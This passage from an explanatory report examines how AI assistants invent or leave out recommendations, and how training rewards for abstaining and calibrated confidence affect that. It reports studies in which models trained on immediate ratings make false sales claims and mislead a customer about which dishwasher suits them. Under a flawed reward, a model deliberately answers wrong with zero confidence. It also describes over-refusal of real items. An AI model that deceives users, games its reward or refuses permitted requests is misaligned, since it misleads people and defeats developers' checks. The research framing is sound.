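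Jung and Gonen's choice of names matters more for recommendations. None of their categories covers restaurants or specialists, and they left out people's names for privacy. Two raters scored the invented events and works 2.6 for specificity on a five-point scale, against 3.6 for rare real ones. Models may be more likely to give false answers about a plausible surgeon's name, since they did so slightly more often for the more natural-looking names.

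Jung and Gonen tested 23 models without web search. They asked whether each thing existed, what it was or meant, and when and where it arose or took place. Another model judged whether each reply abstained or treated the name as real. Six small open models, tested on the full set, gave false answers to 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of the questions about meaning. Across all four kinds of question, the rate of false answers ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. For festivals, the category closest to a typical recommendation, the six models averaged 19% false answers on existence and 42% on what the festival was.

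The other models answered questions about smaller samples. The table gives the percentage of false answers for 1,200 invented events, works and places.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 31.7 | 37.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
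| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, the newest models tested, both did better here than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 3.6 did slightly worse than 3.5. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a meaning for 41.6% of the invented technical terms, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for 37.0%.

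Assistants with web search probably do better. Jung and Gonen noticed that assistants often abstain after a search because it returns nothing. But they point out that a search for a rare name may return a few pages, which the model can still misread, and that some hospitals and other sensitive settings don't allow searches.

### Questions that take existence for granted

A question presupposes something when every direct answer implies it. "Does Dr Marsh see patients on Saturdays?" presupposes that there is a Dr Marsh, because both "yes" and "no" imply that there is. "Is there a surgeon here called Dr Marsh?" doesn't presuppose this, because "no" doesn't imply it.

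Every model in the table did best when asked whether a name existed, which doesn't presuppose that it does. GPT-OSS wrongly confirmed only 4.7% of the invented names when asked whether they existed, but answered as if 80.4% were real when asked where they were. It had enough information to doubt most of the names, but usually didn't use it when the question assumed they were real.

Presupposition can't fully explain how often the models gave false answers. "When did X originate?" presupposes at least as much as "What does X mean?", yet the six small models gave fewer false answers about dates (22%) than about meaning. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer.

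Requests for recommendations nearly always presuppose something, such as live jazz on Mondays or five hand surgeons in one small town. An assistant that can't search could first ask itself whether it knows of any hand surgeon there. The table suggests that this step would stop many false answers, though it doesn't verify that such a surgeon exists. Users can also reword their questions. Anyone checking the posters for the Jurilovca festival would have done better to ask "Is the festival on this year?" than "When is the festival?"

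### Invented businesses and other reasons to abstain

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used names much closer to what people ask assistants to recommend. They had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and product brands, including a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and used a search engine to exclude real ones. They asked 13 models from 2024 to describe the invented ones. Llama 3.1 405B treated 2.3% of them as real, GPT-4o 18.7% and Mistral 7B 78.0%.

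All 13 models did worse with invented species and medicines, where GPT-4o's rate was 65.9%. (The paper's prose gives the opposite order, but its figures are clear.)

AbstentionBench covers a wider range of reasons to abstain. Its 20 sets of questions include more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise, as does a request for a surgeon in a town that has none. Others depend on information that may have changed, which is the problem with currency claims, or on personal taste, which is part of the problem with fit claims. The rest have no known answer or leave out information needed to answer them.

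Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that even the best often answered when they should have abstained. The models did better with a standing instruction that described when to abstain, and it caused few needless abstentions. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes abstention in modern models as poor and says further training can make it worse.

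The three tests would score some replies differently. "Dr Marsh doesn't publish her fees" is an abstention in PhantomBench's categories, but it would probably count as a failure in HalluLens, because the judge checks for signs that the reply treats the invented thing as real. HalluLens's rule is better for a patient deciding whether to travel.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models aren't reliably better at abstaining. In PhantomBench, Qwen 3 models generally improved with size up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the 32-billion-parameter model did worse. Llama 70B gave false answers to 36.2% of the "where" questions about invented events, works and places, compared with 3.7% for Llama 8B.

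The two Llama models also came from different releases, 3.3 and 3.1, and Bang and colleagues' results suggest that the release mattered more than size. In their test, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 6.6% of invented businesses, events and products, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 7.3%, and the newer Llama 3.3 70B accepted 14.8%.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also tend to abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two of them abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The written steps often expressed doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that such models can detect an unsolvable problem internally and still fail to abstain.

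Longer reasoning might make an assistant better or worse at declining when it should. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it made answers more accurate but left abstention unchanged or worse. In PhantomBench, moving GPT-OSS from low to medium reasoning cut its false answers to "where" questions from 80.4% to 67.5%. But at the medium setting, the model finished only about half of those answers before reaching the length limit, and Jung and Gonen scored only the finished ones, so the improvement may not be real.

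### When caution falls on real items

Over-refusal means declining to name real items that the assistant could have recommended correctly. A model that declined every request would be useless, even though it would get a perfect score for avoiding invented names.

Models that abstained more on PhantomBench's invented names also tended to abstain more on real names, and this link was stronger for rare names than for common ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were among the models that abstained most on invented names. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. The rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare names (at most 15 mentions in Dolma) and 0.306 with those for common names, where 1 would mean that the rates rose and fell together perfectly.

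Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use invented names as a stand-in for rare ones. The same result means that a model that is good at declining invented surgeons will probably decline a little-known real one too. Models also declined in much the same ways for both kinds of name, so the patient can't tell from the wording of a refusal whether Dr Marsh is little known or invented.

Bang and colleagues measured refusals on real facts by asking 5,000 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The table shows those results and the results for invented businesses, events and products, all as percentages.

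| Model | Invented names accepted | Real questions refused | Real questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.3 | 56.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 83.1 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.3 | 52.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | 20.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o | 18.7 | 4.1 | 52.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 7.8 | 17.3 |

GPT-4o accepted eight times as many invented names as Llama 3.1 405B, but also answered far more real questions correctly. Mistral 7B accepted many invented names and answered few real questions correctly, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly.

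Many of these refusals were sensible because the model would have got the answer wrong, though Bang and colleagues call them all false because the answers were on Wikipedia and presumably in the training text. Llama 3.3 70B answered about 32 more questions in every hundred than Llama 3.1 70B, which added about 10 right answers and 22 wrong ones. An extra answer therefore had roughly a 30% chance of being right, slightly below the one-third threshold for naming a restaurant around the corner, where a mistake matters little. The estimate compares two models, not one model before and after a change, but it suggests that counting refusals on real items exaggerates over-refusal.

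How much over-refusal matters also depends on how many of the names are real. Suppose 100 patients each ask about a surgeon by name, and 90 of the surgeons exist. A cautious assistant declines on 95% of the invented surgeons and 60% of the real ones, so on average it describes 0.5 invented surgeons and 36 real ones. A bolder assistant declines on 70% of the invented surgeons and 10% of the real ones, so it describes 3 invented surgeons and 81 real ones. The cautious assistant would score higher on a test made only of invented names, but it is the better choice only if describing one invented surgeon does more harm than describing 18 real ones does good.

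Training can accidentally make a model decline too often. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *TIAR* that one method of teaching a model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer made it abstain too much, which cut its accuracy on one set of questions to 69.6%, compared with more than 87% under other methods.

### Who loses when assistants name only famous items

An assistant can also avoid fabrication by naming only items it has read about many times. It then never has to refuse, but it still leaves out the little-known surgeon, and the user doesn't see that anyone is missing.

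In the most complete count, *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and put 96 requests to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search. In 2,208 answers, the four assistants never recommended 85.6% of the venues. Among venues with at least 50 ratings, they left out 72.6%. The lists were short, but they contained 9,791 recommendations in total, and that many random picks would have left out only about 13% of all the venues.

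Having its own website roughly doubled a venue's odds of being recommended, and more reviews and mentions on the web also helped. A venue's star rating made no detectable difference to whether it was recommended, but a higher rating improved its chances of being listed first. Norly, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, funded the study.

*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) tested whether models leave restaurants out because they don't know about them. The researchers asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities on behalf of 320 imaginary users. The models never named 94.2% of the venues, and the newest two, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each left out more than 90%. The researchers then gave the models a list of 100 real venues per neighbourhood and asked for ten. With the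 list, the models almost never invented venues, but they still didn't name 41.5% of the listed venues to any user.

Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models leave venues out. All five models left out the same 18.8% of listed venues. If each had left out venues independently, the overlap would have been 2.0%. When one assistant leaves out a restaurant, others may well leave it out too. A venue's number of Yelp reviews predicted whether a model would name it about 14 times as strongly as its rating did.

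It is unclear how much fabrication this narrowness prevents. Pitenin found only one name that was probably invented, in 0.08% of mentions, compared with 93 recommendations of permanently closed venues. But he couldn't trace 12.1% of the mentions. In the American study, about 24% of the names from the newest two models matched no nearby venue. Giving GPT-6 Luna web search clearly lowered its rate of unmatched names in only two of the five cities. Chen and colleagues counted every unmatched name as a fabrication, while Pitenin counted a name only after investigating it, so the true rates probably lie between the two.

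Small businesses can gain from AI recommendations. Chen and colleagues simulated what would happen if a tenth of restaurant visits followed the models' suggestions. Independent restaurants gained an average of about $14,000 a year each, while each McDonald's lost about $42,000. The models favour places that people write about, and people write more about an admired local restaurant than about another branch of a chain, though a restaurant with regular customers but no website still loses.

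The drop from well-known to lesser-known brands is steeper for business software and services. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) ran about 37,000 searches for *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* and looked for 533 brands in the retrieved pages and the answers. Every leading brand appeared at least once, compared with about half of the specialist and regional ones. In a typical relevant search with one of the models, a leading brand had a 77% chance of appearing and a regional brand had a 3% chance. The researchers work for a company that advises brands on AI marketing, so they too have an interest in the result.

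Little-known researchers face a similar problem. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that references written by language models favour older, highly cited work, which could disadvantage recent and niche scholarship. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that even invented references tend to credit established scholars. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that when asked about obscure people, some models mostly decline, while others always supply a confident but unreliable biography.

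Researchers who study recommendations call this a matter of producer fairness, which *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) defines as not penalising items or sellers for features unrelated to their merit. Users lose as well, since a patient whose assistant names only the famous surgeon in the capital may travel for hours when there is a good one closer to home. The bias could also reinforce itself, as Chen and colleagues warn, because a place that assistants never mention gets fewer visitors and so fewer reviews for later models to learn from.

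Being well known is weak evidence that a venue is still open and almost no evidence that it suits the user. An assistant that looks up each item has better evidence, so it can name obscure ones. The experiment with fixed lists shows that it would also have to compare each candidate with the request instead of picking the names most familiar to it.

### Refusing outright or helping in part

When the assistant can't name anything reliably, it can say so and stop, or it can offer some other help. The best argument for stopping is that the extra help may include false claims. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies that had correctly declined to describe an invented thing. In 23 of them, the model added specific claims about something related, and 11 of those contained an invention or an error. Asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that it knew of no such event, then described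 a Delta plane delayed by a derailment in Atlanta, which Jung and Gonen marked as invented. A patient who reads that the assistant doesn't know Dr Marsh, but that the Riverside Hand Clinic has a good reputation, may drive to a clinic that doesn't exist.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that user studies have generally found that people prefer refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives over bare refusals. Those studies covered requests that an assistant had declined for safety reasons, but the preference is likely to be at least as strong when the request is harmless and the user still needs help, such as finding a surgeon.

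The 64 replies suggest a way to have both. The trouble came from specific facts that the models volunteered, so a partial answer should leave out any new name, date or place that the assistant hasn't checked. It can still explain how to find the surgeon and what to ask:

> I don't know of a Dr Marsh, and I can't search the medical register from here. The register will show whether she is licensed and may list her speciality. If you find her, I'd ask her practice whether she does carpal tunnel surgery and how often.

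By that rule, the assistant shouldn't suggest Dr Marsden from memory unless it is nearly certain that she exists. The same goes for a software package, because a guessed correction to its name could lead a programmer to one that an attacker has registered. If the assistant lists fewer items than the user asked for, it should say that it stopped early. Otherwise, a patient who asks for five surgeons and gets two may conclude that the area has only two.

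## Training assistants when the outcome comes late

Developers who want an assistant to end a list of recommendations early, or to admit that it doesn't know a particular surgeon, have to reward it for doing so in training. Ordinary training often rewards the opposite, because people score a recommendation when they read it, before anyone has driven to the restaurant or tried to book the surgeon.

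### Ratings from people who have not acted yet

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that this second model scores highly.

Suppose a rater compares two replies to a request for a quiet restaurant by the harbour. In the first, the assistant recommends the Old Boathouse, which doesn't exist, and describes its terrace and fresh fish. In the second, it says it can't confirm any restaurant there and suggests a map search. Unless the rater looks up the name, they will probably score the first reply higher. They won't try to go to the restaurant, so they won't discover the error later and correct the score.

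Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how this kind of feedback changes a shopping assistant. They gave Llama 3 8B descriptions of three products and varied the information about one feature of the cheapest, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. When the description didn't mention the feature, the model claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training on immediate satisfaction and in 84.5% after. When the description showed that the feature was missing, the training raised the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 67.9%.

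After the training, the model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still identify what was true about the products, but its sales talk no longer depended much on the truth. Giving such a model more facts would therefore not be enough to make its claims accurate. The trained model made false claims most often about the feature that the description didn't mention, which is the closest match to an unchecked claim that something exists.

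### Showing raters what happened next

The same team had proposed a remedy earlier that year in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), raters see a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

In their shopping test, a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played a customer with one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see each product's description, but the customer saw at most the prices. The customer talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, if anything, and said which store gave better service. It judged the stores either straight after the conversations (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement (hindsight). The researchers trained each chatbot on 10,000 such comparisons, and repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations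 and advice on online courses.

The customer's actual benefit had its own score, separate from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable option scored 1.

After training on immediate feedback, Llama 2 7B averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for benefit. After training with hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but benefit rose to 0.18. Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered benefit in the restaurant and course tests, which used Llama 3 8B.

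A simulated customer might be easier to fool than a person, so the researchers also recruited 200 people for ten of the shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a version of Llama 3 trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with hindsight.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
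| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the conversation, so ratings collected then would have given developers almost no reason to prefer the honest one.

The chatbot can't improve a simulated outcome by describing a product more warmly, because the simulator doesn't see the conversation. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers replaced the 70B simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, the benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

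However, every product and restaurant in these tests came with a description, so the experiments covered misdescribed options but not invented ones. If an assistant invents a restaurant such as the Old Boathouse, a simulator that relies on the assistant's own memory might well simulate a pleasant dinner there, and the rater would then reward the invention. When an assistant claims that something exists or that its details are current, the outcome has to come from a record outside the model.

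Hindsight also shows only how the customer's chosen option turned out. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot knew that a $950 model and a $770 model both had them, but told the customer that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain about paying $180 too much.

### Rewards that make abstention worthwhile

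When a record supplies the right answer, a program can score the model without a rater. The usual right-or-wrong score encourages guessing, as explained earlier. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training method has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If a group contains only false answers and abstentions, the abstentions get a higher score under the new scoring, whereas the usual scoring gives both the same score. If some answers in the group are right, the average rises and abstaining is reinforced less. The model can therefore learn to abstain on some questions and not on others, without anyone labelling which are too hard.

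The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on four sets of factual questions. The table gives Llama's average results as percentages, first answering from memory and then with retrieved documents. Responses that were neither right nor false count as abstentions.

| Training | Documents | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Right-or-wrong score | No | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
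| TruthRL | No | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| None | Yes | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Right-or-wrong score | Yes | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | Yes | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Without documents, TruthRL gave about 33 fewer false answers per hundred questions than the original model, and only one fewer right answer. With documents, it gave more right answers and fewer false ones.

A simpler approach is to teach abstention by example. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled a question "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong, and trained the model to copy the labels. After this training, Qwen without documents gave false answers to 11.3% of questions, slightly fewer than the 12.9% with TruthRL. But it answered only 9.8% correctly, compared with TruthRL's 18.6%.

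When the reward and penalty are equal, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence, but the distant restaurant requires 80%. Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, lets the penalty vary. A false answer scores −λ, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the threshold derived earlier. For the distant restaurant, λ would be 4.

Copies of a small Qwen model were trained on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0 to 20. With no penalty, about 15% of the answers were wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, fewer than 2% were wrong, and the models abstained on 60% to 95% of the hard puzzles but on few of the easy ones. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 for Qwen 3.5 4B cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to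 34.4%. The trade-off was similar on medical exam questions.

Too large a penalty in training can leave the user worse off. If we score the mathematics results with the restaurant's ratio, adding 1 for each right answer and subtracting 4 for each wrong one, the models trained with penalties of 0, 1 and 10 would average 0.43, 0.63 and 0.52 per question. The model trained with a penalty of 10 avoids a few more mistakes than the one trained with a penalty of 1, but gives up far too many right answers.

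Mohamadi and colleagues also took the puzzles that a cautious model abstained on and passed them to a model that was more likely to answer. This raised the share solved to 88.1%, with an average of 2.2 attempts. The same method would work badly for restaurant recommendations, because the question would end up with the model most likely to invent a name. An assistant that can search should look the item up when it is unsure.

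### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A model can also learn to state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence, q, with this reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score described earlier. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

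Suppose the model's answer is that the Old Mill exists, with a stated confidence of 90%. The reward is 0.99 if the restaurant is real and −0.81 if it isn't. If the chance that it's real is actually 70%, a stated confidence of 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while 97% gives only 0.42. When the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, p, the average reward is p², so the reward is highest when the model also chooses the answer most likely to be right.

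Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would have to answer with missing information. With their method, the model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% versus 63.0%). In an experiment on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26.

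The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions. The calibration error there was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 after ordinary training and the 0.40 of the untrained model, but still large. A user would find it hard to use the model's confidence to decide whether to phone a restaurant.

To use this reward for recommendations, a developer would have to attach the assistant's confidence to one claim, such as that the restaurant exists. Otherwise, training might score the assistant's confidence that the restaurant suits the user against whether the restaurant exists.

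### Training one model to follow a confidence target

Reinforced Hesitation needs a separate model for each penalty, but an assistant handles requests with very different stakes. In October 2026, He and colleagues trained a single model to abstain more often when its prompt set a higher confidence target (results given earlier). They also explained why previous attempts had failed.

A routine step in the training method caused the fault. After scoring a group of answers, the usual algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the spread. Suppose a group has four abstentions and four false answers. Each abstention scores 0, and each false answer scores −1 with a 50% target or −9 with a 90% target. After the subtraction and division, the scores are +1 and −1 with either target, so the model can't learn that the higher target calls for more caution.

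He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training, because penalties that grow without limit would otherwise make training unstable. The scaling doesn't affect when answering has a higher expected reward than not answering.

The method worked much less well on obscure facts. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered only 8.3% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified correctly when it had to answer them all. Its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points across targets from 0% to 90%, whereas it never fell short on school mathematics. Its overall score on the obscure facts was below zero, so it would have done better by declining every question.

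Recommending a village restaurant is more like recalling an obscure fact than solving a school mathematics problem, so this result gives developers little reason to hope that a confidence target alone will make an assistant's memory safe to rely on for rare items.

### Learning to fall back without giving up

Abstaining is one safe fallback. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included others, such as undoing a change or handing a task to someone else. Success scored 1, falling back scored c, and an error scored 0. If c is 0.8, trying the task has a higher expected score than falling back when the chance of success is above 80%.

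In experiments, the obvious way to train for this score often failed. One test used a maze where a program could head for the exit or for a safe square that was much easier to reach. When c was 0.3 or more, one standard training method settled on the safe square every time. When c was 0.1, the program almost never used the safe square. Once nearly every attempt ends at the safe square, there are hardly any successes to reinforce, so the program can't easily recover.

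Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm gives successes more weight when they are rare, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task even after it starts falling back often.

Researchers trained Qwen 3 4B on mathematics with instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition, the most careful instruction cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and reduced successes by only 3.1 percentage points. The training also carried over to AbstentionBench, which covers many subjects besides mathematics.

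They also trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which uncovering a mine ends the game. With c at 0.5, the model completed 77.4% of the puzzles and hit a mine in 6.0%. Without a reward for stopping safely, it completed 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. A model trained with a standard method and the same fallback reward completed none and hit no mines. Minesweeper is like recommending with a search tool in that both require repeatedly deciding whether the evidence justifies the next step. But the clues in Minesweeper are always true, unlike those on the web pages about the Jurilovca festival.

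### A proposed training set for recommendations

Only hindsight simulation was tested on recommendations, and in those tests the model was given the options. The other methods were tested on factual questions, mathematics, puzzles or games. None of the studies rewarded a model for looking items up. The design below is therefore a proposal that draws on parts of this evidence, and nobody has yet shown that the combination works.

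The training set would contain requests whose answers the developer already knows, including these cases:

| Case | What a lookup finds | Answer to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rare restaurant with a listing | One map entry and a few recent reviews | Name it plainly and link to the entry |
| Rare restaurant without a listing | Nothing | Say where the assistant looked, and suggest calling before setting out |
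| Invented restaurant | Nothing, or a similar name two towns away | The same as for a real one without a listing, and no switch to the similar name |
| Closed restaurant | Good reviews, then a closing notice | Say that it has closed, and offer another that passes a lookup |
| Renamed product | The maker's page under a new name | Give the new name and mention the old one |

The second and third cases can look identical to the assistant, so it can't learn a different reply for each. It can learn only how often an empty search means that the restaurant is invented. The developer should therefore keep the mix of real and invented items in training close to what the assistant will meet in use. In the earlier example, an unlisted village restaurant still had a 51% chance of being real, because 70% of such candidates were real before the search. If only a quarter of the candidates in the training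 set were real, that chance would be about 13%, and the assistant would learn to drop restaurants that it should have mentioned with a hedge.

Invented items should include names that models have produced, and some should have a convincing web page, as the Weldborough hot springs did. For renamed products, the developer needs to store both names and the model number. Otherwise the scoring program may mark the correct new name as invented.

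Dated records would let the developer score late outcomes without sending anyone to the restaurants. The assistant could answer with search results saved in March, and a program could score the answer against records from June. Some restaurants will have closed in between without warning, which no assistant could have known. Over many examples, the model would still learn from those low scores how often restaurants close and how much to trust an old review.

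The rewards could use the values from the distant restaurant example, with a closed restaurant counting the same as a missing one. Those values already make a reliable lookup worthwhile for most candidates, but the model may still need help to start looking things up. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model, on mathematics problems. Before this training, it said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of them. After reinforcement learning it never did, because there had been almost no abstentions to reinforce. When the researchers first trained it on examples of abstaining, it went on to abstain on 39% of the problems. A developer could similarly begin with worked examples of lookups and add a small bonus for each relevant one. The bonus should end early, before the model learns to search when it doesn't need to.

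Faithful reporting needs a separate reward, which doesn't have to wait for the outcome. As soon as the assistant writes its answer, a program can compare it with the log of the assistant's searches. If the answer says the assistant read the restaurant's website but the log shows only a search engine's summary, the assistant should lose points even if the restaurant turns out to be open. The penalty, averaged over caught and missed claims, must exceed the points the assistant saves by skipping the lookup. If a lookup subtracts 1 point and the program catches one false claim in four, the penalty for each one caught must be more than 4 points.

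### How the training can go wrong

The most obvious failure is an assistant that refuses everything. Jha and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer to a medical exam question and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. They used only about 100 test questions, but the difference between the two models is too large to be chance.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite 3.3 2B abstained | Qwen 3 4B abstained |
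|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 41% |

Abstaining made sense for Granite, which got 46.8% of the questions right before the training. Answering them all would have earned an average reward of about −0.06 per question, compared with 0.3 for abstaining every time. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should abstain under such a reward. Giving it a way to check its answers, such as a lookup, is a better remedy than lowering the reward for abstaining, which would mostly bring back the guesses.

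Heavy refusal can also be temporary. With a penalty of 10, one of Mohamadi and colleagues' models abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but on only 10% later. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. Developers should therefore track throughout training how often a model declines items that are rare but real.

A model can learn to hedge every recommendation if its reward ignores the effort that hedges require of users. After the imperfect check described earlier, a restaurant that passed had about a 96% chance of being real. Naming it plainly is then worth 8.0, and hedging is worth 7.6 after subtracting 2.0 for the user's phone call. If the reward leaves out the call, hedging appears to be worth 9.6, and the model will learn to hedge even restaurants that passed the check. The reward also overvalues hedges if it assumes that every user phones.

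An assistant could also earn a high score by naming only famous items. The question-answering tests can't reveal this because they don't let the model choose an easier question. Suppose a rare restaurant would be worth 10 to the user if it exists, while a famous one would be worth only 4 but is 99% certain to exist. With a perfect lookup, the rare restaurant has an expected value of 6 and the famous one about 3.6. But if the reward gives 10 for any real restaurant, the famous one's expected score rises to 9.5. The developer needs to score fit as well as existence, and to include requests for which the best answer is an obscure place.

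Finally, a model may learn to score well instead of serving the user. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small change to the RLCR reward can cause this. If the Brier term counts double, a model that has a chance p of being right and honestly states that confidence earns 2p² − p on average. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero.

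After training with the doubled term on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs missing, Qwen 2.5 3B answered 9.6% of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 21.0% after training for correctness alone. Under rewards with this kind of flaw, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. Such a reply is perfectly calibrated, so developers can't detect the problem from the calibration score. The original RLCR reward didn't cause the problem, and the doubled one did almost no damage on one of the mathematics sets, so a developer who tested only on that set would have missed the problem.

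Loose title matching would be even easier to exploit, since it would pass the invented "Brightwood Alpine Train Set with Tunnel". Passing an invented title distorts a percentage in an audit, but in training it rewards the model, which will then tend to produce more invented titles. A developer could catch this by having people phone or visit a sample of the recommended places, as long as the developer never uses their findings as a training reward.

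## Measuring whether an assistant recommends well

Testers can check whether the places an assistant recommends are real by phoning or visiting them. They then need a score to compare assistants. The most common score, plain accuracy, can rank the more harmful assistant higher.

Suppose ten people each ask two assistants for a restaurant in an unfamiliar town. The bold assistant names one every time, and eight of the ten exist. The cautious assistant names six, all real, and declines the other four times. Over all ten requests, accuracy is 80% for the bold assistant and 60% for the cautious one. But if a wasted journey does four times as much harm as a real restaurant does good, the bold assistant scores 8 − 2 × 4 = 0 and the cautious one scores 6.

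### Choosing the penalty

The result depends on the penalty for a false item, which also sets the confidence threshold for naming one.

| Penalty for a false item | Threshold | Bold assistant | Cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 90% | −10 | 6 |

According to *Answer or Abstain* (2026), evaluations use thresholds of 75% and 90%, at which the cautious assistant wins easily. Because no single threshold suits every user, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes scoring models at several thresholds and reporting how often they abstain and how good their stated confidence is. It notes that the values for right, wrong and declined answers affect the ranking only through the threshold, so testers need to vary only the threshold.

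Large penalties also make small tests unreliable. With a penalty of 4, the two assistants differ by 0.6 points per request. In a test of ten requests, chance would typically shift that gap by about 0.65 points. With 400 requests, the typical shift would be 0.1.

Older recommender systems could choose only from a catalogue, so their tests did not need to penalise invented items. Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models*, give the example of a "PalmSky Beach Resort" that appears in no database. They argue for measuring relevance, factual support, bias and safety separately, though they base this on a literature review, not an experiment.

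### AA-Omniscience

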